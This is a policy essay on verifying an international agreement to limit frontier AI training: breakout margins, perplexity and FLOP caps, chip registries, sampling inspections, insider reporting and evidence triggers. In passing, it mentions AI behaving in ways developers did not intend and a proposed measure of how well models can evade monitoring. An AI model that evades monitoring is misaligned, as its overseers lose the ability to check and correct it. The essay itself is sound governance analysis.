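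The research ban is the weakest part of the design. MIRI's team has written that it does not yet have a precise definition of the forbidden research or a settled way to check for it. The team is still cautiously optimistic because it thinks few people have the relevant skills. The annotations cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a huge budget. The team also proposes a list of approved techniques for any declared run above 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could not then test new ideas at scale on monitored chips, though someone with hidden chips still could.

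The most drastic proposal would destroy many or all of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print their circuits. One version would also break up the engineering teams so that their knowledge is lost. Supporters argue that governments control physical objects better than ideas, that few lithography machines exist, and that most of the financial loss would come from halting AI anyway. This design gives by far the longest open breakout, since a defector would have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything.

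A Plan A forecaster's objection to dismantling is that any chips that stayed hidden would give their owners a bigger advantage, because rivals would have no advanced AI. A supporter of dismantling replied that the owners would still need robots, factories and new chips to turn a capable AI system into power, and that other states would notice these in a world with no advanced computing. Plan A would leave all of them in place for a cheater to seize. The forecaster thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but was unsure.

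| Design | Covert breakout | Open breakout | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Over a decade to a decisive lead, by its authors' estimate; much faster for a known capability | Faster each year as the legal stock grows | About 2040 |
| MIRI's halt | Longer if the research ban works; rivals stand still meanwhile | Fast, unless monitors can disable the chips | None |
| Dismantling | Depends on the chips that survive, which nobody can replace | Years | None |

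A fourth option, which combines parts of these, is to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve. A Lightcone employee who worked on the scenario described this variant of Plan A and guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would help most with open breakout. Judging by the table of tolerable chips, it would also need good searches for hidden chips, because covert projects would benefit from the better methods.

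### Perplexity as a yardstick

A ceiling on capability needs a unit of measurement. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), one of OpenAI's leaders, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

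A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Perplexity* expresses how hard the next token is for the model to guess, as a number of equally likely options. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which in this example is 0.69. Lower values are better. Both numbers measure the results of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good answers, to teach the model to solve problems and write code.

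Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models score lower per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit.

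Perplexity has an advantage for an agreement that must tolerate delay. Developers can measure it repeatedly during a declared run, so monitors could stop the run as it approached the limit instead of waiting to test the finished system. A perplexity limit also accounts for better training methods, which a FLOP threshold does not.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave the company's own figures and welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss alone. First, such a limit ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149),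 so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers could game the measure at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who helped write Plan A, agree that the measure can be gamed. Their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would have to read the training code and data and try to draw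 out abilities that a company had disguised. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first standard that the parties could improve. They would favour it more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods, because a stockpile would let anyone who broke the limit catch up quickly.

Gaming is especially damaging to the margin because a developer that can disguise an overly capable model can build it on declared chips, so the tolerable number of hidden chips no longer matters. Kaplan suggests that companies also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are harder to define, and some can be taken only after training. An agreement would probably need limits on perplexity and FLOP to stop training runs early, and tests of finished models to catch what those limits miss.

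### The distance between the ceiling and the danger

A ceiling just below the dangerous level leaves almost no margin, even with perfect measurement, because permitted systems would already be nearly dangerous and a violator would need only a short extra step to reach that level.

The capability scale gives a rough idea of how much margin an agreement needs. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models gain about 13 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. At that pace, a violator would gain about 20 points during 18 months of lag and response, and 47 points in 42 months. The agreement's ceiling would have to be at least that far below the dangerous level. Kaplan's scores seem to use the same scale, where 20 points is slightly less than the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released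 eleven months apart. A covert project with few chips would progress more slowly than OpenAI did, so a 20-point margin may be more than it requires, but a party that broke out openly with all its chips could require an even larger one.

The distance is still needed when the parties fear AI. One participant in the Plan A discussions argued that two rivals who both fear AI would agree on a lower ceiling, but that each would still gain power by going slightly above it. A lower ceiling would then change the level at which cheating starts but leave the reason to cheat. Others in the discussion thought that governments frightened enough to sign might not want to cheat.

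The distance also shrinks while everyone complies. Ivanov compared 19 published models and found that, at a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by about 7 points a year, or 52 percent of the usual pace. A perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress if leading companies' closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain. OpenAI's record points in this direction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's models improved greatly through later training. At 7 points a year, models that comply with a fixed cap would cover a 20-point distance in about three years.

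### Limits that fall, reviews and expiry dates

The margin for hidden chips shrinks on a similar timetable. With threefold progress, a state that hides 10,000 chips at signing has a breakout time of 35 months, which leaves a margin of 17 months. A state that hides the same number a year later starts with better methods and needs only 23 months, which leaves a margin of 5 months. The margin shrinks by a year for each year the agreement lasts. This holds at any steady rate of progress, as long as the violator would still gain by waiting.

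The next table shows how long the illustrative agreement would keep a positive margin, assuming that lag and response together take 18 months and the lag and hidden stock stay fixed.

| Hidden chips | Methods improve 3 times a year | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 3.5 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 100 H100e | 5.6 years | 7.9 years | 17 years |

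Cutting the hidden stock tenfold adds about two years of response time if methods improve threefold a year, and six or more if research has slowed. This is a good argument for cutting the stock and slowing research at the same time.

The simplest remedy to write into the agreement is a threshold that falls on a schedule. To keep covering the same capability under threefold annual progress, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^26 after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. But the schedule doesn't lengthen the breakout time of hidden chips. To keep the margin from shrinking, the parties would also have to lower the number of hidden chips they can tolerate from 46,000 to 15,000 after one year and 5,000 after two, or shorten the detection lag and response time.

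The limit should fall automatically unless the parties vote to stop it, so that whoever wants a looser limit has to find the votes. If the reduction needed a new agreement every year, a party that benefits from a loose limit could block it just by delaying.

Nobody knows the rate of progress in advance, so the parties need to correct the schedule regularly. Every year, an inspectorate could have a monitored laboratory train a model to the same reference capability with the best known methods and record the FLOP used. That would measure published progress but miss methods that a covert project kept secret, so the parties should lower the limit somewhat faster than the measurement implies.

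The MIRI draft also provides for sudden changes. The head of its inspectorate could immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the 15-member council approved it. This suits a breakthrough that cut the compute needed for training tenfold overnight. The full conference of parties would review the treaty only every three years, by which time threefold progress a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 27. The limits would need updating sooner, and the draft lets the inspectorate propose changes to them at any time.

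Designers also have to decide when the agreement ends. The MIRI treaty would have no end date. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice but would have to remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. If it complied, other states would have a year's warning before it could openly break out. Plan A's supporters expect any deal to break down eventually. *Introducing Plan A* cites the New START treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and says the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before hidden compute and cheaper training undermine it.

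An expiry date can hide a loss of margin if negotiators choose it for political reasons. The 2015 Iran deal was to lift its main limits on centrifuges after ten years and on enrichment after fifteen, and Barack Obama conceded that year that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15. An AI agreement's expiry date should instead be the date when its estimated margin reaches zero, minus the time needed to negotiate a replacement. For the illustrative agreement with 10,000 hidden chips, threefold progress and six months of talks, that is 11 months after signing. Hardly any government would ratify a treaty that short, so the designers need a smaller hidden stock, slower research or a faster response before they sign.

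The expiry clause should also specify what happens if the talks fail. If all limits would then end, a party that wants to race could just let the talks fail. A safer default would keep the declarations and inspections in force and freeze new large runs until the parties agree on new limits. Any party could still withdraw, but only openly, so the others would know at once.

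## Designing reporting and inspection

The illustrative agreement protects its parties only if each state hides fewer than about 46,000 H100e and uses its declared chips in the way it reports. Reporting and inspection have to establish both conditions. Several governments already have some practice with reporting because they have required AI developers to notify them about large models or serious incidents.

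### What existing reporting rules deliver

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that they will |
| US executive order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters | Commerce Department | Every quarter, under a draft rule that never took effect |
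| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million | State authorities | Within 72 hours of a critical safety incident |

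The EU rule comes closest to requiring developers to declare a training run. Regulators presume that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission even if it plans to contest the presumption. The 100,000 hidden chips in the illustrative agreement would pass that threshold in three days. An honest developer with the same chips would have to notify the Commission by about day 17, nine months before the run ended.

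Joe Biden's order of October 2023 also required anyone who owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second in one data centre to report its location and total computing power. That threshold is the peak speed of 100,000 H100e, so the illustrative hidden stock would have been exactly at the threshold in one data centre and well below it if split evenly between two. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

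In California and New York, the size of a model helps decide which developers the law covers, but an incident triggers the deadline for reporting. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither state requires developers to announce when they start a training run.

These rules weren't written to expose a state's covert project, and they couldn't do so. They all depend on companies reporting on themselves. The EU's rules concern models that developers put on the European market, and exempt AI used only for military or national security purposes. Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but a state with its own chips would have escaped that requirement. Still, these laws are a start toward the legal power each party to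 an agreement would need to make its companies declare chips and training runs.

### The baseline declaration

The parties would begin by declaring the AI chips in their territory in a registry. A useful entry gives a chip's serial number, type, owner and building, and the owner updates it when the chip is sold, moved or scrapped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such a registry as highly feasible in under a year because it needs no new technology.

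*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates declarations of who owns chips from declarations of what the chips are doing. The second kind includes models, data and code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Ownership information is less sensitive, so the parties can exchange it first and in more detail.

The parties to an agreement also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have about the same computing power as 33 H100s. Covering every such processor would mean regulating homes and small businesses, but exempting them would let a violator collect computing power legally. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

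A chip that a state leaves out of the baseline stays hidden until someone finds it. For a state with 2 million H100e, about China's stock at the end of 2025, limiting hidden chips to 46,000, or 2.3 percent of the total, requires a baseline that is nearly 98 percent complete. If the stock grows to 20 million before the parties sign, the baseline has to be 99.8 percent complete. A delay in signing therefore means the first count has to cover more chips and miss a smaller share of them.

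Inspectors can test a baseline by treating it as a set of accounts:

chips received − chips exported − chips destroyed = chips declared + chips unexplained

Suppose factory and customs records show that 2.05 million H100e were delivered to a state. The state declares 1.95 million and proves that it has destroyed 40,000. The remaining 60,000 may be in a secret data centre or a bankrupt company's warehouse, but the agreement cannot tolerate a gap that large, so the inspectors have to keep looking.

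This check works because the total number of chips is known even when their locations are not. A smuggled chip may be missing from every record in the country where it ended up, but the factory that made it still has one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the general point that it is hard to prove no secret project exists, but a finite supply of chips limits how big one can be. The more chips inspectors account for, the smaller the largest possible violation. The check is weakest for a state that makes its own chips, because it could falsify both the factory's records and the buyer's, so inspectors there would also need access to the factories.

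Baker and colleagues also suggest using the financial accounts of companies that buy chips and the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts. A violator can forge documents, but the forgeries have to match the books of every supplier and bank involved.

### New chips at the factory

Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could be based there, as American inspectors once were at the Votkinsk missile factory, to record each batch and follow it to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking the machines that print the most advanced circuits would probably prevent covert chip production for years. They would put most effort into following chips and treat searching for secret data centres as a supplement.

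The parties could also require new chips to answer signals from servers around the world, so that the delay in each reply would show roughly where the chip was. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity. A government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough to stop a state from doing this. They estimate that secure enough chips are at least two years away.

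Adding a separate monitoring processor may be faster than redesigning AI chips. Engineers would seal it in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip, where it could report the chip's location or record its work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another for production and fitting. But someone has to find the existing chips first, so the boxes can't replace a good baseline.

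Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on security features inside chips. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products, and engineers can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The parties would do better to start with paper records and factory inspectors, then add devices as they pass hostile testing.

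### How many chips inspectors have to check

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposed methods, inspectors can start visiting declared data centres almost at once to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Inspectors could never examine millions of chips one by one, but a random sample is enough to find a large violation.

Suppose that a state misuses a share *f* of its declared chips and inspectors check *n* chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one misused chip is:

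1 − (1 − f)^n

If the state misuses 1 percent of its chips, each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing the misused chips. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one misused chip. The result is almost the same whether the state has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

| Share of declared chips misused | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
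|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In the illustrative agreement, a run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts a year occupies about 79,000 chips, or 4 percent of a stock of 2 million. Inspectors who make 75 checks therefore have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those chips. If a violator spread the run over three years, it would need only a third as many chips, but inspectors making 75 checks a year would make 225 checks in that time and still have a 95 percent chance of picking one.

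This arithmetic assumes that an inspector can recognise a misused chip, even if it went back to legal work months earlier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. At random moments, software built into each chip would briefly freeze it and copy the part of the AI model in its memory. The software would then compute a *hash* of the copy, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The owner would keep the copy, and the hash would go into memory that the owner can't rewrite or to a server that the inspectors trust.

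When inspectors choose that chip, they read the hash and ask for the matching copy of the model. They also ask for a transcript of the training run that produced it, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. They can re-run selected parts, rather than the whole run, in a facility both sides trust and check whether the results match. If the transcript is missing or false, the inspectors have found a problem even though the run is over.

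A check can catch a run only if the chip made at least one copy during it. If chips make a copy every ten days on average, half of those in a run will have made one after a week and 95 percent after a month. Shavit multiplies this probability by the share of chips in the run to get the effective *f*. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability, would then take about 232,000 checks a year. This assumes there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 2,300 a year, the work of two or three inspectors.

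Checking declared chips therefore takes little effort compared with the rest of the system, if the recording works. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a copy made before the run passes the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. Inspectors who want to catch a run at 10^27 FLOP must therefore set the threshold at 5 × 10^26. They also learn nothing about undeclared chips by checking declared ones.

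### Six layers of verification

If the parties rely on a single verification method and it fails unnoticed, they could have false confidence for years. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Some chips have early versions, which a state could probably defeat |
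| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters show whether declared work explains the power used | Needs new devices and a trusted facility to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start with little preparation |
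| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepts | Already operating |

Estimates of how long the technical layers would take differ. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow two to three years for their sealed processor. Baker and colleagues give no date but list unsolved problems for every technical layer, and expect that violators could get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. Despite their short estimate for the devices, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. On that estimate, an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, insiders and spies until about 2032.

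The sensors' imprecision is also a problem. If power readings can account for a state's 2 million H100e only to within 5 percent, 100,000 H100e could be doing undeclared work inside monitored buildings. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared share does little harm. In the illustrative agreement, the sensors would need to be at least twice as accurate, even if the state had no hidden chips elsewhere.

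An agreement could already limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run existing models on text, but they would struggle to train a large model together. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes about 28 hours. Inspectors can check the cabling without seeing any code. The limit would also lengthen open breakout, because a state that left the agreement would have to rewire its data centres first. But it would hinder legal work with video, and newer training methods that exchange compressed updates only occasionally could weaken it.

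More layers inside declared sites help only up to a point. Baker and colleagues note that a sensible violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would almost certainly notice misuse of declared chips, the violator will use hidden ones, so extra money should go to the baseline and the search for undeclared sites.

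### Records that outlast the lag

Records kept for years let inspectors detect past violations as well as current ones. Suppose inspectors visit each declared site every two years and a violator trains a model there for nine and a half months. If the chips' records last only 30 days, a visit can expose the run only if it falls during the run or in the month after it, which happens 44 percent of the time. If the records last for years, the first visit after the run ends can expose it, even if that visit comes nearly two years later.

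Nuclear inspectors have used old evidence to check countries' past production. South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later admitted that it had built bombs. IAEA inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to check how much uranium it had made. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis showed that it had done so several times over some years. The contradiction led the IAEA to request a special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993.

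The parties have to create their own evidence of AI training, because it leaves no radioactive residue as nuclear work can. They can use hashes of the data, which take up almost no space and reveal nothing about it. If each new hash also covers the one before it, nobody can delete or change an old entry without breaking the chain. The parties can exchange the hashes every week and keep the data itself sealed. Years later, an inspector can ask for the data behind any hash, and an owner who has lost or altered that data can't produce a match.

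The records must last longer than the longest lag the designer plans for. In the simple model of discovery with a 12-month median, one project in ten remains unseen for more than 40 months, so five years is a reasonable minimum. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data a model processes for a month would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it, so keeping it for five years would add less than 1 percent.

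Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping records than cost. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping users' questions and the model's answers for a short period, perhaps days, because they can include medical records and state secrets. An inspector who comes two years later would find a hash and no data to compare it with. The parties could keep training transcripts and model snapshots for years, but only a small sample of user data. The inspectors would choose the sample from the hashes, without seeing the contents, so the owner could not decide which records to keep.

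Old records can't undo a finished run, but they help a late response by showing what the violator built and when. They also worry a government that is deciding whether to cheat, because a secret run on declared chips stays discoverable for as long as the records exist, even if later governments want it kept secret.

### Undeclared sites and the 24-day procedure

Records and sampling don't cover undeclared buildings. Satellites, purchasing records and intelligence can suggest where to look, but Baker and colleagues class satellite images and public information as supplements because a careful violator could avoid both. They also recommend that inspectors examine declared data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms. Inspectors will sometimes also need to enter undeclared sites that the host insists have nothing to do with AI.

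The 2015 Iran deal set a timetable for resolving disputes over access to suspected nuclear sites. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work, it first asked Iran for an explanation, and if the answer didn't satisfy it, it could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission made up of Iran, the six world powers and the EU had seven days to decide what Iran must do. A decision needed five of the eight votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had three days to carry out the decision, which made the limit 24 days from the request for access.

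Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a small site, and that the period did not start until the agency had finished asking questions. Defenders replied that uranium traces survive cleaning. Later events gave each side some support. In January 2020 Iran refused a request under its Additional Protocol for access to two old sites. It did not let inspectors in until late that summer, but they still found traces of uranium. By then the United States had left the deal, and the other members had little leverage to enforce any timetable.

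A 24-day delay would do more harm under an AI agreement, because the evidence is easy to move. The 100,000 hidden chips, if they were H100s, would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or roughly 100 truckloads. A state could empty the building in a few nights. Inspectors would still find heavy power and cooling equipment, which would be suspicious but would not show what the chips had done. The computing done during the delay matters less, since 24 days would add 8 percent of the threshold to the run.

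The parties can separate securing a site from entering it. Inspectors could be allowed to watch the exits within 24 hours of a request, using cameras and their own staff, while the dispute over access continues. A host that had done nothing wrong would lose little, since nobody would have gone inside. The agreement should also set a deadline for the first request for information, so that a long exchange of letters can't delay the inspection timetable. Remaining disputes would be settled by a vote that no single state can block.

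### Channels for insiders

People who work on a covert project know about it from the beginning. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini. These lists leave out many of the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff who would also notice something.

The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much harder a small team is to expose than a large one. If each of 300 insiders has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will, and the median time to the first report is under three months. With 30 insiders, the chance falls to 26 percent and the median rises to more than two years. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be lower because a state would choose loyal people for a secret project.

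Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require a state to send relevant employees, one by one, on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. An anonymous telephone line would be of little use to someone whose government monitors their phone. Every visit would last the same time, so its length would not reveal who had reported something. During the visit, employees could compare their employer's declaration with what they know. Even someone who had never heard of a violation might notice that the declaration omitted a team or a cluster.

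Rewards and protection make reporting more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest asylum and point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their tips. Paying only for claims that inspectors can confirm would discourage false accusations. The reporting channel must also have limits, or the host will call it spying. The parties could agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask and forbid handing over models, data or code. Staff at a project the state has hidden completely would never appear on the list for visits, so they would need a way to make contact from abroad.

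### What inspection gives away

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm compliance usually learn other things too. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same. But what it sees may also help it attack, so the rival refuses to be that open. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reassures one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists.

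Harack and colleagues identify three conditions that make the conflict worse: the information is sensitive, the inspectors see more than they need, and the other side could not have learned the information by spying. As an example of the first, they cite Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to examine the civilian biotechnology industry and might learn its trade secrets.

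Daley, who warned that compliance data also reveal how fast a state could mobilise, claims that better monitoring can narrow the scope for agreement. A state may accept fewer instruments or exclude more sites if the instruments are more capable. If Daley is right, better instruments could shorten the detection lag on paper but lead to a weaker treaty.

Technical researchers reply that inspectors can check data without seeing it. In *confidential computing*, for example, a chip runs a program that both sides have read in advance and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack and colleagues also propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The inspected state would send in encrypted data whose hashes match the ones it published earlier, the inspectors would send in their tests, and the data centre would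 release only the verdict. Baker and colleagues want that verdict to be as short as a yes or no.

These methods protect large secrets better than small ones. If a guarded facility leaked 1,000 bits a second, a spy would need about 250 years to extract a model of a trillion bytes, but only 80 seconds to extract a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method. The methods therefore protect finished models much better than the ideas that would shorten a rival's covert breakout. Each side also has to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues would let both sides examine the designs, and let the inspected state take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, also discuss how the United States and China could develop such tools in a way that both trust.

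Encryption helps less with Daley's objection, because the number of chips is the secret. Baker and colleagues see this as manageable and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object if chips become central to their power. They explore keeping chips in a sealed, monitored container that the owner can move to a secret location. Another option is to exempt some military chips, but inspectors can't tell an exempt chip from a hidden one that is doing forbidden work. Exempt chips therefore count toward the 46,000 uninspected chips the agreement can tolerate. If the armed forces keep 30,000 exempt chips, the agreement can tolerate only 16,000 hidden ones.

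Delaying some checks can also reduce the conflict. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties negotiate how far checks should lag behind the work they cover. If methods improve threefold a year, a two-year-old training method needs nine times as much compute as the latest one, so its owner loses less by revealing it. A state might therefore let inspectors count its chips and read its power meters within days, but open its training transcripts only after two years. The quick checks would have to protect the margin, and the transcripts would later confirm what the chips had been doing.

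## Setting triggers on late and partial evidence

A *trigger* is a condition in an agreement that starts a stated response when it is met. Evidence that arrives in time to be useful is usually partial, such as a batch of chips that nobody can account for or a building that uses more electricity than its owner can explain. Parties that act on such evidence will sometimes act against an innocent state, but if they wait for proof, it may arrive after the violator has finished. Better inspection reduces both errors, but for any given quality of inspection, a trigger that makes one error rarer makes the other more common.

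### What one warning sign proves

Suppose a party has a 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year, and a warning sign appears that year in 60 percent of cheating cases and 5 percent of honest ones. In 2,000 such cases, 100 parties cheat and 60 of them show the sign. The other 1,900 are honest, but 95 of them show it too. The sign therefore appears in 155 cases, and only 60 of them, or 39 percent, are violations.

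A second, independent sign with the same rates would appear in 36 of the 60 cheating cases and in about 5 of the 95 honest ones, which raises the probability of cheating to 88 percent. In general:

odds of cheating after a sign = odds before × (rate among cheats ÷ rate among honest parties)

Each sign in this example multiplies the odds by 12, so the conclusion depends heavily on where a government starts.

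| Suspicion before any sign | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 59% |
| 5% | 39% | 88% |
| 20% | 75% | 97% |

Krass warned in 1985 that states tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes they already hold. The table suggests that they would disagree even without that bias. A trusting government and a suspicious one can both reason correctly from the same sign and put the chance of a violation at 11 and 75 percent. The agreement should list the signs that count as triggers, because the parties will not agree on how suspicious to be.

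The second sign helps only if it is independent of the first. If a bankrupt company sells its chips to an unregistered data centre, inspectors may find both missing chips and an unexplained power load, with the same innocent cause. If the two signs always appear together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 39 percent.

If an honest party has a 5 percent chance of showing a warning sign each year, it has a 40 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm in ten years. Designers can raise or lower that chance by changing how many signs are needed to trigger a response.

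| Rule | Cheating cases that set it off within a year | Chance of a false alarm against an honest party in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two signs | 84% | 64% |
| One particular sign | 60% | 40% |
| Both signs in the same year | 36% | 2.5% |

Nobody yet knows how often the proposed signs of an AI violation would appear in honest or cheating countries. The parties could estimate the honest rate before signing by looking for those signs at data centres in countries that nobody suspects. Daley wants such tests to use evasion methods that the parties choose in advance, with disclosed funding, independent repetition and stated margins of error. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades.

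### Cheap steps first

The parties can avoid choosing between the rules in the table if they attach different responses to different amounts of evidence. Let *C* be the harm a step does if the accused party is innocent, and *L* the harm it prevents if the party is cheating. The step is worth taking when the probability of cheating is above:

C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose that acting early against a real violation prevents 30 units of harm. A request for clarification that harms an innocent party by 1 unit is worth making when the probability of a violation is above about 3 percent. An inspection that harms an innocent party by 10 units is worth making above 25 percent. Suspending the agreement might do 90 units of harm if the accusation is wrong, so it is justified only above 75 percent. With the probabilities given earlier, one sign justifies the request and the inspection, and two signs justify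 suspension. Reversible steps have a lower *C* because the harm stops when the mistake is discovered.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to act on ambiguous findings. Inspectors can investigate the specific sites or people in question in ways that would be too expensive to apply everywhere. In extreme cases, they could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while they look into a suspected violation. That would be expensive, and it would give assurance only about declared clusters. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a violator could not commit a serious breach through many small, ambiguous ones.

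The ladder below applies these ideas to the illustrative agreement. The deadlines for clarification and access come from MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and the other deadlines are examples.

| Step | What starts it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for clarification | One listed sign | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
| 2. Focused checks of records, chips and staff | No explanation, or one that does not account for the sign | 7 days |
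| 3. Challenge inspection of a suspected site | The sign is still unexplained | Vote within 24 hours, entry within 24 hours of the vote |
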